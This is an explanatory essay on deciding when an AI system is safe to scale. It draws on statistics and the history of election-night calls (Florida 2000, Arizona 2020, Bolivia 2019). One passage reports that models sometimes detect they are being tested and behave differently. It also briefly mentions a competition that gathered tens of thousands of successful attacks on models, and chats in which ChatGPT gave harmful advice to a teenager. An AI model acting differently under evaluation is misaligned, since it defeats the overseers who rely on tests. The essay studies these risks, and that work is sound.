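# When enough evidence has arrived to declare an AI system safe to scale

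## What does it mean to call an AI system safe to scale?

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system to successively larger or less restricted groups of people, with a decision between stages. Several leading developers did this in 2026. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their newest models only to small groups of trusted partners, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

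The developer eventually has to decide whether many more people should have the system, based on the evidence so far from the small group's use. News organisations face a similar problem on election night, when their election desks (teams of analysts) declare a winner while officials are still counting votes. A *call*, whether about a race or an AI system, is a declaration that treats the matter as settled before all the evidence is in. A *false call* is one that the full evidence would have contradicted, which for an AI system means declaring an unsafe system safe.

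### The decision at each gate

Suppose a developer has given a new assistant to 1,000 vetted people. The next gate would open it to 100,000 people, and the one after that to everyone. At each gate the developer can expand access, hold it steady while more evidence comes in, or roll back, which means withdrawing or restricting a system after access has widened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes similar options in existing guidance and regulation, under which developers should reassess the risk after adding safeguards and, if it is still unacceptable, add more, halt the deployment or recall the system. OpenAI went through a similar cycle when it paused limited internal use of a long-running model, fixed what it could and restored limited access (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI, 2026).

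The developer needs to count exposures and severe events. An *exposure* is a unit of use in which harm could occur, such as a session, a task or a mile driven. A *severe event* is a harm serious enough that its rate decides whether the system may be scaled; an agent deleting a company's database might qualify. Suppose the developer will tolerate at most one severe event in 100,000 sessions. If each of the 1,000 people holds ten sessions, the pilot yields 10,000 sessions. The next stage, at the same pace, would yield a million, and a system exactly at the tolerated rate would cause about ten severe events. The developer cannot derive the tolerated rate from statistics. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, whereas AI companies apply their own thresholds, and do so unevenly.

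"Safe to scale" is a claim about a system in a particular setting, so it may not hold when the setting changes. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that deploying a system in one specific setting probably won't do serious harm. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) similarly advises organisations that adopt AI to approve a use at a proposed scope, and to work out which of the old evidence still applies whenever that scope changes. Expanding access from 1,000 vetted people to 100,000 strangers is a large change of scope, so a developer would need to reassess its earlier evidence before doing so.

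Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give the decision to stop testing a form that also suits a gate. The tester fixes a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and looks for a stopping time T such that

P(R_T < ε) ≥ 1 − α.

Here R_T is the probability, at the moment of stopping, that the next session produces a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. R_T can instead be the rate of severe events. With α at 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the tester accepts at most a 5 percent chance of stopping while the risk is still at or above the tolerance. A developer who declares a system safe to scale without stating the tolerance and α might still be right, but outsiders can't tell what the developer has promised.

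### Some statistical vocabulary

A *random sample* is one in which chance alone decides what is included. If reviewers draw 1,000 of the pilot's 10,000 sessions by lottery, they have a random sample of the pilot but not of future public use, because the developer chose the pilot's users.

A *confidence bound* is a limit on the true rate, calculated from a sample. Suppose the reviewers find a factual error in 10 of their 1,000 sessions. The best estimate is 1 percent, but the sample could by chance have a lower error rate than the pilot as a whole. The 95 percent upper bound is about 1.7 percent, and bounds calculated this way fall below the true rate at most 5 percent of the time.

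A *stratum* is a group of voters, users or tasks that analysts count and project separately from the rest. Suppose an AI assistant makes errors in 1 percent of sessions with programmers and 5 percent of sessions with students. If 90 percent of pilot sessions are with programmers and the rest are with students, the overall error rate is 1.4 percent. If 60 percent of sessions after release are with students, the rate will rise to 3.4 percent, even though the assistant has not changed. A developer that measured each stratum separately could have predicted this increase.

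A *hypothesis* is a statement about the world that data can count against, such as "severe events occur in more than one session in 100,000". Testing it can lead to two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is holding back a system that is within tolerance. A *missed danger*, the false call defined above, is expanding a system that is not within tolerance. A developer can avoid all missed dangers by never expanding, or all false alarms by always expanding, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

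*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) considers the same two errors in a much smaller decision, whether to release a single generated answer to the user. It also distinguishes the chance of releasing an answer when the underlying system is not up to the task from the share of released answers that are wrong. The distinction also applies to whole systems. Suppose a test passes 5 percent of unsafe systems and half of safe ones. If 20 in every 100 systems are unsafe, the test passes one unsafe system and 40 safe ones, so about 2 percent of the systems that pass are unsafe. If 80 in every 100 are unsafe, the same 5 percent error rate means that four unsafe systems pass along with ten safe ones, so more than a quarter of the systems that pass are unsafe.

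The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is the chance one gave it before seeing the data, and the *posterior probability* is the chance one should give it afterwards. Suppose the developer of the assistant initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system is bad, averaging one severe event per 10,000 sessions, and an 80 percent chance that it has the tolerated rate of one per 100,000. The pilot's 10,000 sessions then pass without a severe event. This would happen 37 percent of the time with a bad system and 90 percent of the time with a tolerable one, so the probability that the system is bad falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent. The clean record is some evidence that the system is tolerable, though perhaps weaker evidence than most people would guess.

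### Who has to prove what

The conclusion a developer may draw from that clean record depends heavily on its starting assumption. If it assumes the system is safe until harm appears, it tests the hypothesis that the rate is within tolerance, and only surprising data can overturn that hypothesis. A clean record is unsurprising, so the system passes. If the developer assumes the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, it tests the hypothesis that the rate is above one in 100,000, and it needs data that such a system would rarely produce. A system just over the limit would get through 10,000 sessions without a severe event about 90 percent of the time, so the pilot has ruled out very little and the developer must wait to scale. The bad system from the last example, which has a better than one-in-three chance of a clean pilot, would cause about 100 severe events among the next 100,000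 people.

Failing to find harm is different from showing that harm is rare, and medical statisticians have complained for decades that people confuse the two. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had put the number needed at 1,800. The trial had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval allowed the cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

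The usual remedy is an equivalence test, or a non-inferiority test where only one direction matters. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that the researcher names the smallest effect that would matter (the margin), assumes the true effect is at least that large, and tries to reject that assumption. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) stresses that the researcher must choose the margin before collecting any data. Otherwise, a developer could look at the harm rate and then set the margin just above it.

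Moving the burden of proof also changes what a developer gains by collecting evidence. Under "safe until harm is seen", a system passes most easily with a short pilot and poor monitoring. Passing that way is nearly impossible under "unsafe until shown otherwise", and more data help any system that really is comfortably within tolerance.

The stricter rule can be hard to meet. European pesticide regulators often used to treat a field study's failure to find significant harm as evidence of safety. The European Food Safety Authority's 2023 guidance on bees instead requires a study to show that the loss in honeybee colony size is significantly smaller than 10 percent, at a fairly lenient error rate of 20 percent. According to *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026), most field studies that risk assessors simulated from typical data on control colonies failed this test. A study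 may fail only because colonies vary a lot and it was too small, so failure does not show that a pesticide is dangerous. The equivalent result for an AI system is a hold, and a developer that combines a strict tolerance with a small pilot should expect many holds.

Some of the statistical methods proposed for AI safety cases place the burden of proof on the developer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes non-inferiority tests and confidence bounds on harm rates. It also includes a less strict example, in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. If the burden of proof is on the developer, the upper confidence bound must also be below 0.25, and with a small test it could easily be higher.

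There is a reasonable case for deploying a system before the proof of its safety is complete. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that, if AI improves gradually, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn how to make the next system safe from how people use the current one. A developer that demanded proof before allowing any outside users might wait forever, since some of the proof can only come from use. Yet OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also puts a burden on developers earlier, during training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

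These positions are compatible if the burden grows with the number of people exposed. For most kinds of harm, 1,000 vetted and closely monitored users can do only limited damage, and they supply evidence that no test will. The same uncertainty about harms is much harder to justify at a million sessions. But even a demanding standard covers only the harms that someone has identified. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

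### How far the election comparison goes

| Election | Staged deployment |
|---|---|
| Ballots | Exposures, such as sessions or tasks |
| Counties | User groups or kinds of task (strata) |
| Exit polls | Pre-release tests |
| Votes still outstanding | Future use |
| The leader's margin | The gap between the upper bound on the severe-event rate and the tolerated rate |
| Retracting a call | Rollback |
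| The certified final count | Nothing |

Some of these pairs match more closely than others. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, whereas pre-release tests mostly use prompts that testers wrote or selected for difficulty. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, add that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Retracting an election call corrects the record, but rolling back an AI system prevents further harm without undoing the harm already done.

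The last row shows a more serious problem. An election has a fixed number of ballots, so a candidate who leads by 60,000 votes with 50,000 left to count cannot lose. A developer can't do the same calculation because there is no fixed number of sessions. The pilot's 10,000 sessions equal 1 percent of the next million, and more will follow.

Without a final count, it is also hard to learn from past decisions. Election desks find out within weeks whether their calls were right. A developer may never hear about some of the harm that follows from expanding, and if it holds back, it won't find out what would have happened if it had expanded.

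Unlike ballots that have already been cast, users and systems change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that beta testers may bring different tasks from those of the general public, and that tasks may shift over time. Their method can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones if the tester knows its size and it stays within limits, but that is hard to know for 99,000 people who have not yet used the system. They note that if the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, the problem would be hopeless, since past sessions would carry no information about future ones. Real deployments are presumably much more stable than that, but they do drift. Williams and colleagues compared rates of misbehaviour across several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series and found that the variation within a single deployment was often larger than the change from one model to the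 next. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, confound that comparison, but they also make it harder to extrapolate from a pilot.

Widening access can itself cause the harm the developer is trying to measure. Opening a system to 100,000 people lets in some who want to abuse it, and a single user who finds a way around the safeguards can publish it for everyone else. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers. They also observe that harm often comes from a system's combined behaviour over many uses. Their example is a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him harmful advice in many separate chats over several months. A developer that counts sessions one at a time could record each of those chats as a minor fault and miss the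 severe event.

Finally, an election desk is not a candidate, and officials keep counting votes whatever it decides. A developer, by contrast, has a commercial interest in the result it declares and controls the supply of evidence. If it holds at 1,000 people, with ten sessions each per round, it would need a hundred rounds to gather as much evidence as the next stage would produce in one.

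## How is an election called before all the votes are counted?

An election desk can call a race once it knows that the uncounted votes cannot change the winner, often long before officials finish counting. In the United States, no national body collects results on election night, and official certification can take up to a month. The Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative that has covered presidential elections since 1848, therefore compiles its own count and declares winners. In 2024 it expected to do this in nearly 5,000 contested races (Yoon, 2024, *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years*).

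### How the Associated Press calls a race

AP does not call a race until the last polls in it have closed, as Meir explains in *How does AP call races?* (2024). It can then call some races at once, before officials release any votes. WHYY's *If the polls just closed, how can AP already declare a winner?* (2024) gives the examples of Wyoming, which Donald Trump won by 44 points in 2020, and Massachusetts, which Joe Biden won by 34. Such a call requires both a history of lopsided results and matching findings from AP VoteCast, a large survey of voters and nonvoters. AP runs no VoteCast survey in the District of Columbia, so it waits for votes there even though Democrats have long won the capital overwhelmingly.

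In most contested races, the desk needs actual votes. AP hires reporters who collect totals from county and precinct officials, and in a general election it makes as many as 21,000 updates an hour (Sweedler, 2025, *How and why the AP declares winners on election night*). Analysts follow the count county by county and compare it with earlier elections. If a Democrat is running a few points ahead of her party's last result in every county reporting so far, in a state the party narrowly won last time, she may be heading for a more comfortable win.

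The desk also has to estimate how many ballots remain and where they are. Officials don't know on election night exactly how many people voted in each race, and postal ballots may keep arriving for days. AP therefore estimates the turnout and tracks how much of it officials have counted. In the tightest races, it may ask them how many ballots they still have. The type of ballot matters too, because since 2020 Democrats have been more likely to vote by post and Republicans to vote in person on election day. An early Republican lead may shrink if officials count in-person votes first, but it could be the first sign of a comfortable win if they start with postal ballots.

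The desk then assesses whether the trailing candidate can catch up. If not, AP declares a winner. In the most important close races, every member of the decision team must agree. If a large lead contradicts what the team expected from past results or the survey, it reviews the count before making a call. Yoon adds that victory speeches, other organisations' calls and lobbying by campaigns play no part. A concession never decides a call either, although it can confirm that a close race won't go to a recount.

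### The catch-up calculation

Suppose the leader is L votes ahead with U votes outstanding, and ignore minor candidates. If the trailing candidate wins a share s of the outstanding votes, the gap narrows by sU − (1 − s)U, which is (2s − 1)U. The candidates draw level when this equals L, so the trailing candidate needs more than

s = (1 + L/U) / 2.

If L is larger than U, the required share is above 100 percent and the trailing candidate cannot win. Otherwise the desk must compare the required share with a forecast of the share that candidate will get.

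An election might have 1,000,000 ballots, with 600,000 cast in person and counted first, and 400,000 cast by post. If the in-person ballots split 55 to 45, the leader has 330,000 votes and the trailing candidate has 270,000, so the lead L is 60,000 and the number of uncounted ballots U is 400,000. The trailing candidate needs more than 57.5 percent of the postal ballots to win. If the desk expects that candidate to get 65 percent of them, or 260,000, then it expects the candidate to win with 530,000 votes, or 53 percent, even though viewers see the other candidate ahead by ten points with 60 percent of the vote counted.

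Whether the desk should call the race for the trailing candidate depends on how much it trusts its forecast of 65 percent. Suppose the errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of the forecasts land within 3 points of the truth. The forecast is 7.5 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the share the trailing candidate needs, so the leader would win about 0.6 percent of the time. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the leader would win about 7 percent of the time.

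The first postal ballots would help the desk test its forecast. If 100,000 of them split 35 to 65 as expected, the lead falls to 30,000 and the trailing candidate needs only 55 percent of the remaining 300,000. If they split 45 to 55 instead, the lead is 50,000, the required share rises to 58.3 percent, and the desk has good reason to doubt its forecast.

### When a desk makes no call

AP uses two labels for competitive races it hasn't called. A race is "too early to call" while officials are still counting large numbers of votes. It is "too close to call" if there is still no clear winner once officials have counted everything except late-arriving absentee ballots and provisional ballots, whose validity they have yet to check. AP may also decline to call a race with a margin below half a percentage point, unless it concludes that a recount could not change the winner.

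NBC, by contrast, labels a race "too close to call" once it is statistically confident that the final margin will be under 5 points, according to NBC Boston's *How does NBC News project the outcomes of races?*. This can happen with many votes outstanding. NBC has a separate category for races with too little data.

AP's distinction helps a developer that decides to hold. If the pilot has been too small to show much, more sessions will help. If the rate of severe events is very close to the tolerated rate, even a huge number of sessions may not show which is higher, and the developer would do better to improve the system than to run more sessions.

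News organisations also differ in how sure they say they must be. AP aims to be right "100% of the time" and does not describe its calls as projections. NBC New York reports that NBC's desk projects a winner only when it is at least 99.5 percent confident. The two standards are probably closer than they sound, because AP must also accept some risk of error. It calls most races well before the count is complete, using estimates of turnout and of how the remaining ballots will split. If AP waited until the lead exceeded the number of outstanding votes, it could not call a 53 to 47 win until officials had counted about 94 percent of the ballots, assuming the percentage lead stayed the same throughout the count.

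A desk that waits for 99.5 percent confidence should get fewer than one call in 200 wrong, because most races are lopsided and the desk is far surer of those. The president of CBS News counted six bad calls in more than 2,000 races since the 1960s, or about 0.3 percent, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001). Because that rate includes so many easy races, it is a poor guide to how often desks get the close ones wrong.

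### Florida, 2000

That hearing took place because of how the television networks called Florida in the 2000 presidential election. On the night of 7 November, they called the state for Al Gore shortly before 8 p.m. Eastern time and withdrew the call at around 10 p.m. At about 2:15 a.m. they called Florida, and with it the presidency, for George W. Bush, then withdrew that call within about two hours. Bush won the state after five weeks of legal dispute, so the first call was wrong. The second named the eventual winner, but nobody could have known that when the networks made it.

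The networks and AP jointly owned the Voter News Service (VNS), which ran exit polls, collected votes and gave all its owners the same data and projections. Early in the evening, its exit poll put Gore more than 6 points ahead in Florida. AP's editors had expected a very close race and distrusted the figure, but the first actual votes from sample precincts seemed to confirm it, and AP called the state for Gore at 7:53 p.m. According to *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001), some of the networks' own experts already doubted the VNS models.

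ABC's review found three main causes of the Gore call:

- The exit poll overstated Gore's lead, but the first precincts to report were atypical and made it look as though the poll had understated it.
- VNS expected fewer absentee votes than people actually cast, and those votes favoured Bush slightly more than it had predicted.
- The VNS system compared the results with the 1998 election for governor, although the 1996 presidential race was a better match.

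ABC concluded that it probably would not have made the call if any one of these errors had been absent. The Research Triangle Institute, which VNS hired to review its methods, found a more general fault in the measures of uncertainty on the desks' screens, which left out some important sources of error. An analyst who read the screen correctly could therefore still run a much higher risk of a false call than it showed.

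The Bush call was a catch-up calculation with the wrong numbers in it. At about 2 a.m., Bush appeared to be some 50,000 votes ahead with 180,000 outstanding. AP later worked out that a faulty data storage device in Volusia County had inflated his lead by 20,000, and that about twice as many votes remained as VNS had estimated, because turnout had been higher than it forecast. Putting AP's figures into the formula gives:

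| | As it appeared | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Bush's lead | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Votes outstanding | 180,000 | 360,000 |
| Share Gore needed | 63.9% | 54.2% |

ABC made its call believing that Gore needed more than 63 percent of the remaining votes. He actually needed about 54 percent, and many of the uncounted ballots were in heavily Democratic precincts. Shortly after 3 a.m., Bush's lead was down to about 6,300 votes, and minutes later it was roughly 2,000.

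AP did not join the second call, although its count also contained the Volusia error at the time. Its reporters and editors in Miami and Washington believed Gore still had a slim chance, even if the VNS estimate of the outstanding vote was right. They also had reason to doubt that Bush's lead would last, because AP's count showed the lead falling from over 100,000 at 1 a.m. to about 45,000 shortly after 2 a.m., and to less than 16,000 within another fifteen minutes.

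AP did not declare a winner, even as editors around the country phoned to ask why. David Westin, the president of ABC News, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that there is "a lot of competitive pressure" on a desk when four rivals have already projected the next president. Three outside reviewers appointed by CNN blamed "excessive speed and hypercompetition". They pointed out that the networks had pooled their data collection, mainly to save money, and then raced each other to interpret the same data a few minutes sooner.

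*The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls* concludes that the networks largely failed to acknowledge their common source, which gave viewers the impression that five independent research efforts had reached the same answer. But the later calls added little evidence to the first. Several safety evaluations of an AI system would have the same weakness if they all used the same test questions.

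By February 2001 the networks had each promised not to call a state until all its polls had closed. CNN also decided not to call a state when the counted margin was below 1 percent, to rely on exit polls only when they showed a large lead, and to pay for a second source of precinct results in the closest states. It calculated that these rules would have prevented both Florida calls and delayed its calls in ten states by at least 30 minutes.

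ABC wanted to insulate its decision desk from competitors' calls, while CBS planned to move its desk into the studio so that analysts would hear what reporters were finding. CBS also planned to put the desk under a senior manager who could resist the pressure to follow rivals. The CBS review also recommended tougher criteria for the closest races and checks against several vote counts, according to CBS News' *Election Night*. Viewers would be told whether an uncalled race was too close to call or lacked enough data.

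The Research Triangle Institute considered the decision rules themselves inappropriate for data that arrived continually. It recommended rules based on sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with when to stop and decide as data accumulate.

### Arizona, 2020

At 11:20 p.m. Eastern time on 3 November 2020, Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden. AP followed about three and a half hours later, based on the time TheWrap (2020) gives, and the other main networks waited until nine days after the election. Biden won the state by 10,457 votes out of nearly 3.4 million, or 0.3 percentage points.

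When Fox called Arizona for Biden, he led by 8.5 points with an estimated 73 percent of the vote counted, and Trump needed about 61 percent of the rest, according to Axios' *How media decision desks declare history* (2024). Arnon Mishkin, who ran Fox's decision desk, said he expected Trump to get no more than 45 or 46 percent of the outstanding vote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Fox News analyst Arnon Mishkin called Arizona for Biden* (2020). His team had debated for about half an hour whether it was time to make the call, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of Fox News's election decision desk defends Arizona-for-Biden call* (2020). Until then, the team had classed Arizona as a state where it could tell who would win but was not ready to call. In the end, Trump won 59 percent of the remaining vote, about two points short of what he needed.

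Two days after the election, the Trump campaign's *Fox News And The AP Needs To Rescind Their Arizona Projection* (2020) listed seven news organisations that had declined to call Arizona. A Fox anchor put the campaign's argument to Mishkin on air. More than 600,000 votes were outstanding, many of them early ballots that people had dropped off on election day, and the campaign expected Trump to win over 60 percent of them. Mishkin dismissed this with "If a frog had wings," but the campaign's forecast turned out to be much closer than his.

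Whether the call was justified at the time is still disputed. iMediaEthics' *AP's Post-Election Analysis Shows Its Early Call for Arizona on Election Night* argues that it was not. VoteCast, the survey that both Fox and AP used, had Biden ahead by 6.2 points, but his true margin was 0.3. iMediaEthics argues that neither organisation would have called the state so early if the survey had shown the true margin. The polling analyst Nate Silver advised both to retract the call. David Scott of AP replied that the survey was not the primary evidence, that Biden still had a comfortable five-point lead when AP made its call, and that he would do the same again.

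The result alone can't show whether the call was justified, because a desk that called races at 80 percent confidence would still be right four times out of five. The reasons for the call are more informative. Mishkin's forecast had Trump falling about 15 points short of the share he needed. To meet NBC's standard of 99.5 percent confidence with that margin, a desk would have to believe that its forecast had a standard deviation of less than 6 points. The forecast missed by 13 or 14 points in Trump's favour, and such a desk should expect a miss that large in his favour only about 1 percent of the time. Fox may have been unlucky, but it seems more likely that its desk was too sure how postal voters would behave in an election that the pandemic had made unlike earlier ones. If so, the call was correct but overconfident, and a developer that expands access after a limited pilot may have made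 the same mistake even if no disaster follows.

After Arizona, AP put much more effort into explaining its calls, which Meir describes as its most important innovation for 2024. Fox "essentially fired" two executives after the outcry, according to ABC News (2024), though the call had proved right. One of them, Chris Stirewalt, thought it natural that other desks had become more careful as a result. Competition had pushed desks to call too early in 2000, and the reaction to Arizona gave them a reason to wait that also had little to do with the evidence.

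Desks still differ widely in how long they wait before calling a race. In 2024, the election data company Decision Desk HQ called the presidency for Trump at 1:22 a.m. and Fox did so at 1:46, according to the company's *Election Night 2024 By The Numbers* (2024). AP, ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC made the same call between 5:30 and 5:34 a.m.

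## Why do the first results mislead when they do not arrive in random order?

If officials counted ballots in random order, election desks could call most races within minutes, because a random sample of 10,000 ballots gives each candidate's share to within about one percentage point. In practice, officials count whole counties and whole types of ballot at a time, so the *reporting order*, the order in which results become known, is often related to the results themselves.

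*Forecasting Elections from Partial Information Using a Bayesian Model* (2021) shows how much the order can matter. It describes a method for calling the winner in Indian constituencies from successive rounds of counting, which assumes that the rounds are independent. The method picked the wrong winner in the constituency of Baisi, but when the researchers shuffled the same rounds into random orders, it picked the right one 99.97 percent of the time.

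### The error in a partial count

Suppose officials have counted a fraction f of the ballots. A candidate has a share A of these and will turn out to have a share B of the rest, so the final share is fA + (1 − f)B. Anyone who simply extrapolates the partial count will estimate A, and the error is

A − [fA + (1 − f)B] = (1 − f)(A − B).

The error disappears only if the count is complete or the two groups of ballots split the same way. Suppose the desk's forecast in the earlier example is right, so the trailing candidate wins 45 percent of the in-person ballots and 65 percent of the postal ones. Postal ballots make up 40 percent of the total, so the error before they are counted is 0.4 × (45 − 65), or −8 points.

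The sample size does not appear in the formula. If an analyst draws 100 in-person ballots at random, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 55 percent, which happens to include the true result of 53 percent. With 10,000, the interval narrows to 44 to 46 percent, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

An American magazine made this mistake on a large scale in 1936, when it predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. It had polled mostly car owners, telephone owners and its own subscribers, groups that included few of Roosevelt's core supporters. Roosevelt carried every state except Maine and Vermont. *Forecasting with nonrepresentative polls* recounts that George Gallup and other pollsters forecast the result reasonably well from much smaller representative samples.

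### The blue shift

In American presidential elections, votes counted after election night tend to favour Democrats. The legal scholar Edward Foley named this the *blue shift*, after the party's colour. In *Explaining the Blue Shift in Election Canvassing*, Foley and Stewart (2015) dated the start of its persistent growth to the 2004 election. In the 2012 results, they found that states with more provisional ballots had more late votes, but states with more postal ballots did not. When they extended the data to 2016, they found that states with more postal ballots also had more late votes.

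The average shift is a poor guide to the shift in any one state. *The Blue Shift in the 2020 Election* (Curiel, Stewart and Williams, 2021) found that Joe Biden gained about one percentage point nationally after the Thursday morning following the 2020 election, almost exactly as much as Hillary Clinton had gained in 2016. But the shift varied much more between states than in 2016, from 10.3 points toward Biden in Alaska to 3.3 points toward Donald Trump in New Jersey.

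The shift can also reverse during a single count, as it did in Georgia:

| Time | Votes reported | Biden's share of the two-party vote |
|---|---|---|
| After the first hour | 281,914 | 47.1% |
| 11:00 p.m. | 3,291,575 | 45.0% |
| 3:14 a.m. | 4,719,993 | 48.9% |
| Certified result | All | Just over 50% |

A random sample of 3.3 million votes would have a margin of error of about 0.05 points. The 11 p.m. count was off by about 5 points, some 90 times as much. An analyst who extended the decline in Biden's share since the first hour would have been even further off. Georgia's pattern was common. Stewart (2024), in *Blue Shift, Red Shift?*, counted 31 states in which Biden's share started above its final level and then dipped below it.

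The direction of the bias depends on which total one is counting. Pantazi (2026) writes in *Charted* that in every national election since 2018, the congressional votes reported by 9 p.m. Eastern time were 4 to 9 points more Republican than the final result, mainly because Florida and other Republican-leaning states count quickly. In 2022, Florida alone supplied 40 percent of the Senate votes reported by that hour. Yet in 19 states, including Florida, the early count was more Democratic than the final result in every election from 2020 to 2024, so the national and Florida totals needed corrections in opposite directions.

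The margin in a single race can change a lot as votes are counted. In Ohio's 2024 Senate race, the candidates were tied at 9 p.m. with half the votes counted, and the Republican won by 4 points, so he must have won the second half by about 8. In Alaska in 2020, the Republican senator led by 28 points with 37 percent counted and won by 13, so he must have won the remaining votes by only about 4.

Desks can learn some of these patterns from earlier elections, but the patterns differ between states and can change when the rules do. Curiel and colleagues found that counties with many postal ballots reported late in only about half the states. Georgia now requires counties to report early in-person and postal votes within an hour of the polls closing, and Stewart expected this to release as much as 75 to 80 percent of the state's votes at once. A correction based on Georgia's 2020 count would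 then be out of date.

### Bolivia, 2019

People can also mistake a shift in late results for evidence of wrongdoing. In October 2019, Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, needed a ten-point lead over his nearest rival, Carlos Mesa, to avoid a runoff. With about 84 percent of the preliminary count complete on election night, he led by 7.87 points. The electoral authority then published no updates for almost a day. When updates resumed, he led by 10.15 points, and his final margin was 10.57.

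The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change in trend. Three weeks after the vote, its preliminary audit listed the late shift among several concerns. Within hours, the heads of the military and police asked Morales to resign, and he fled to Mexico.

By the error formula, the last 16 percent of votes had to favour Morales by about 25 points for him to finish 10.57 points ahead. That is much larger than his 7.87-point lead in the votes counted earlier, but Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, show that his average margin had been climbing all evening, from near zero in the first polling booths to transmit their results to about 40 points in the last.

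Idrobo and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Bolivia drafts its poll workers at random from the voters registered at each booth. Better-educated workers tend to finish the paperwork slightly faster, and better-educated voters were less likely to support Morales, so booths where he had less support tended to report earlier. Almost all booths reported within four and a half hours, so at the busiest time a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of the reporting order. Once they controlled for education, region and how rural the area was, much of the trend disappeared.

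The OAS claimed more specifically that Morales's share jumped suddenly after 95 percent of the preliminary count. Idrobo and colleagues attributed the jump to how the OAS drew the trend line. The OAS averaged nearby points, which can distort a line at its ends. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted short sloping lines instead, the jump vanished. In a formal test, they estimated the jump at 2.7 points, with a confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3. The OAS also reported a striking late rise in the slower, definitive count. Its graph sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came right after 7:01 a.m., and the rise disappeared once the times were in the right order.

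Irfan Nooruddin, the political scientist who did the analysis for the OAS, had already defended it in Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* (2020). He accepted that late booths might come from Morales's strongholds but thought the size and suddenness of the change still needed explaining. In the department of Chuquisaca, for example, Mesa led by an average of 12 points in the first 95 percent of the count and trailed by 44 in the rest.

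Nooruddin (2020) then answered the critics in *Comment on the 2019 Bolivia Presidential Election and OAS Statistical Analysis*. He wrote that his results held even with the sloping lines they recommended, and that he had not excluded the 1,511 polling stations they said were missing. Those stations had no preliminary time stamps, so he had reported them in separate tables. He also pointed out that he had never alleged fraud, and that his work accompanied 86 pages of findings from OAS monitors in Bolivia.

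The critics have the stronger statistical argument. Nooruddin's reply does not address the sorting error, which was found after the OAS's replication files became public. Even a real jump would prove little, because officials verified the tally sheets in random order from those that had arrived. Suppose a candidate's share rises steadily from 10 to 60 percent over 100 sheets. If officials verify the first 50 as they arrive and then pause until the rest are in, the 50th sheet shows about 35 percent, while the next, drawn at random from the remaining sheets, will average about 47, so the pause alone produces a jump of about 12 points. None of this rules out fraud, and Idrobo and colleagues claim only that the trends can be explained without it.

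Researchers have continued to dispute whether an earlier vote shows what the late count should have looked like. Escobari and Hoover (2020), in *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, used a 2016 referendum as a control and reported statistically significant fraud. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024), in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, replied that the 2019 results were already converging on the 2016 results before the count paused. They also saw no reason why the results of two elections should shift in the same way during the count, since a wider gap between urban and rural voters would be enough to change the pattern.

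A rise in the harm rate after access widens is the developer's equivalent of the late shift. The rise could mean that an update has made the system worse, or only that different people have started using it.

### Predicting the votes that are missing

An election decision desk can avoid extrapolating from the counted votes by predicting the uncounted ones separately. A member of the CBS decision desk told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that in 2020 the desk modelled "what data we didn't yet have", in particular how Democratic or Republican the areas with unreported absentee ballots were. By 1:30 it seemed obvious to this analyst that Biden would win Georgia, Pennsylvania and four other close states.

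*Forecasts from nonrandom samples* (Pavía-Miralles, 2005) describes a forecasting method that relies on polling stations' results being consistent from one election to the next. The method combines each station's past results with the new ones as they come in, and Pavía-Miralles tested it on the 1995 election for Valencia's regional parliament. The simplest version is to measure the average change in a candidate's share at the counted stations since the last election, and assume the same change at the uncounted ones. If the candidate's share at uncounted station j was x_j last time and the average change is d, the prediction for that station is x_j + d.

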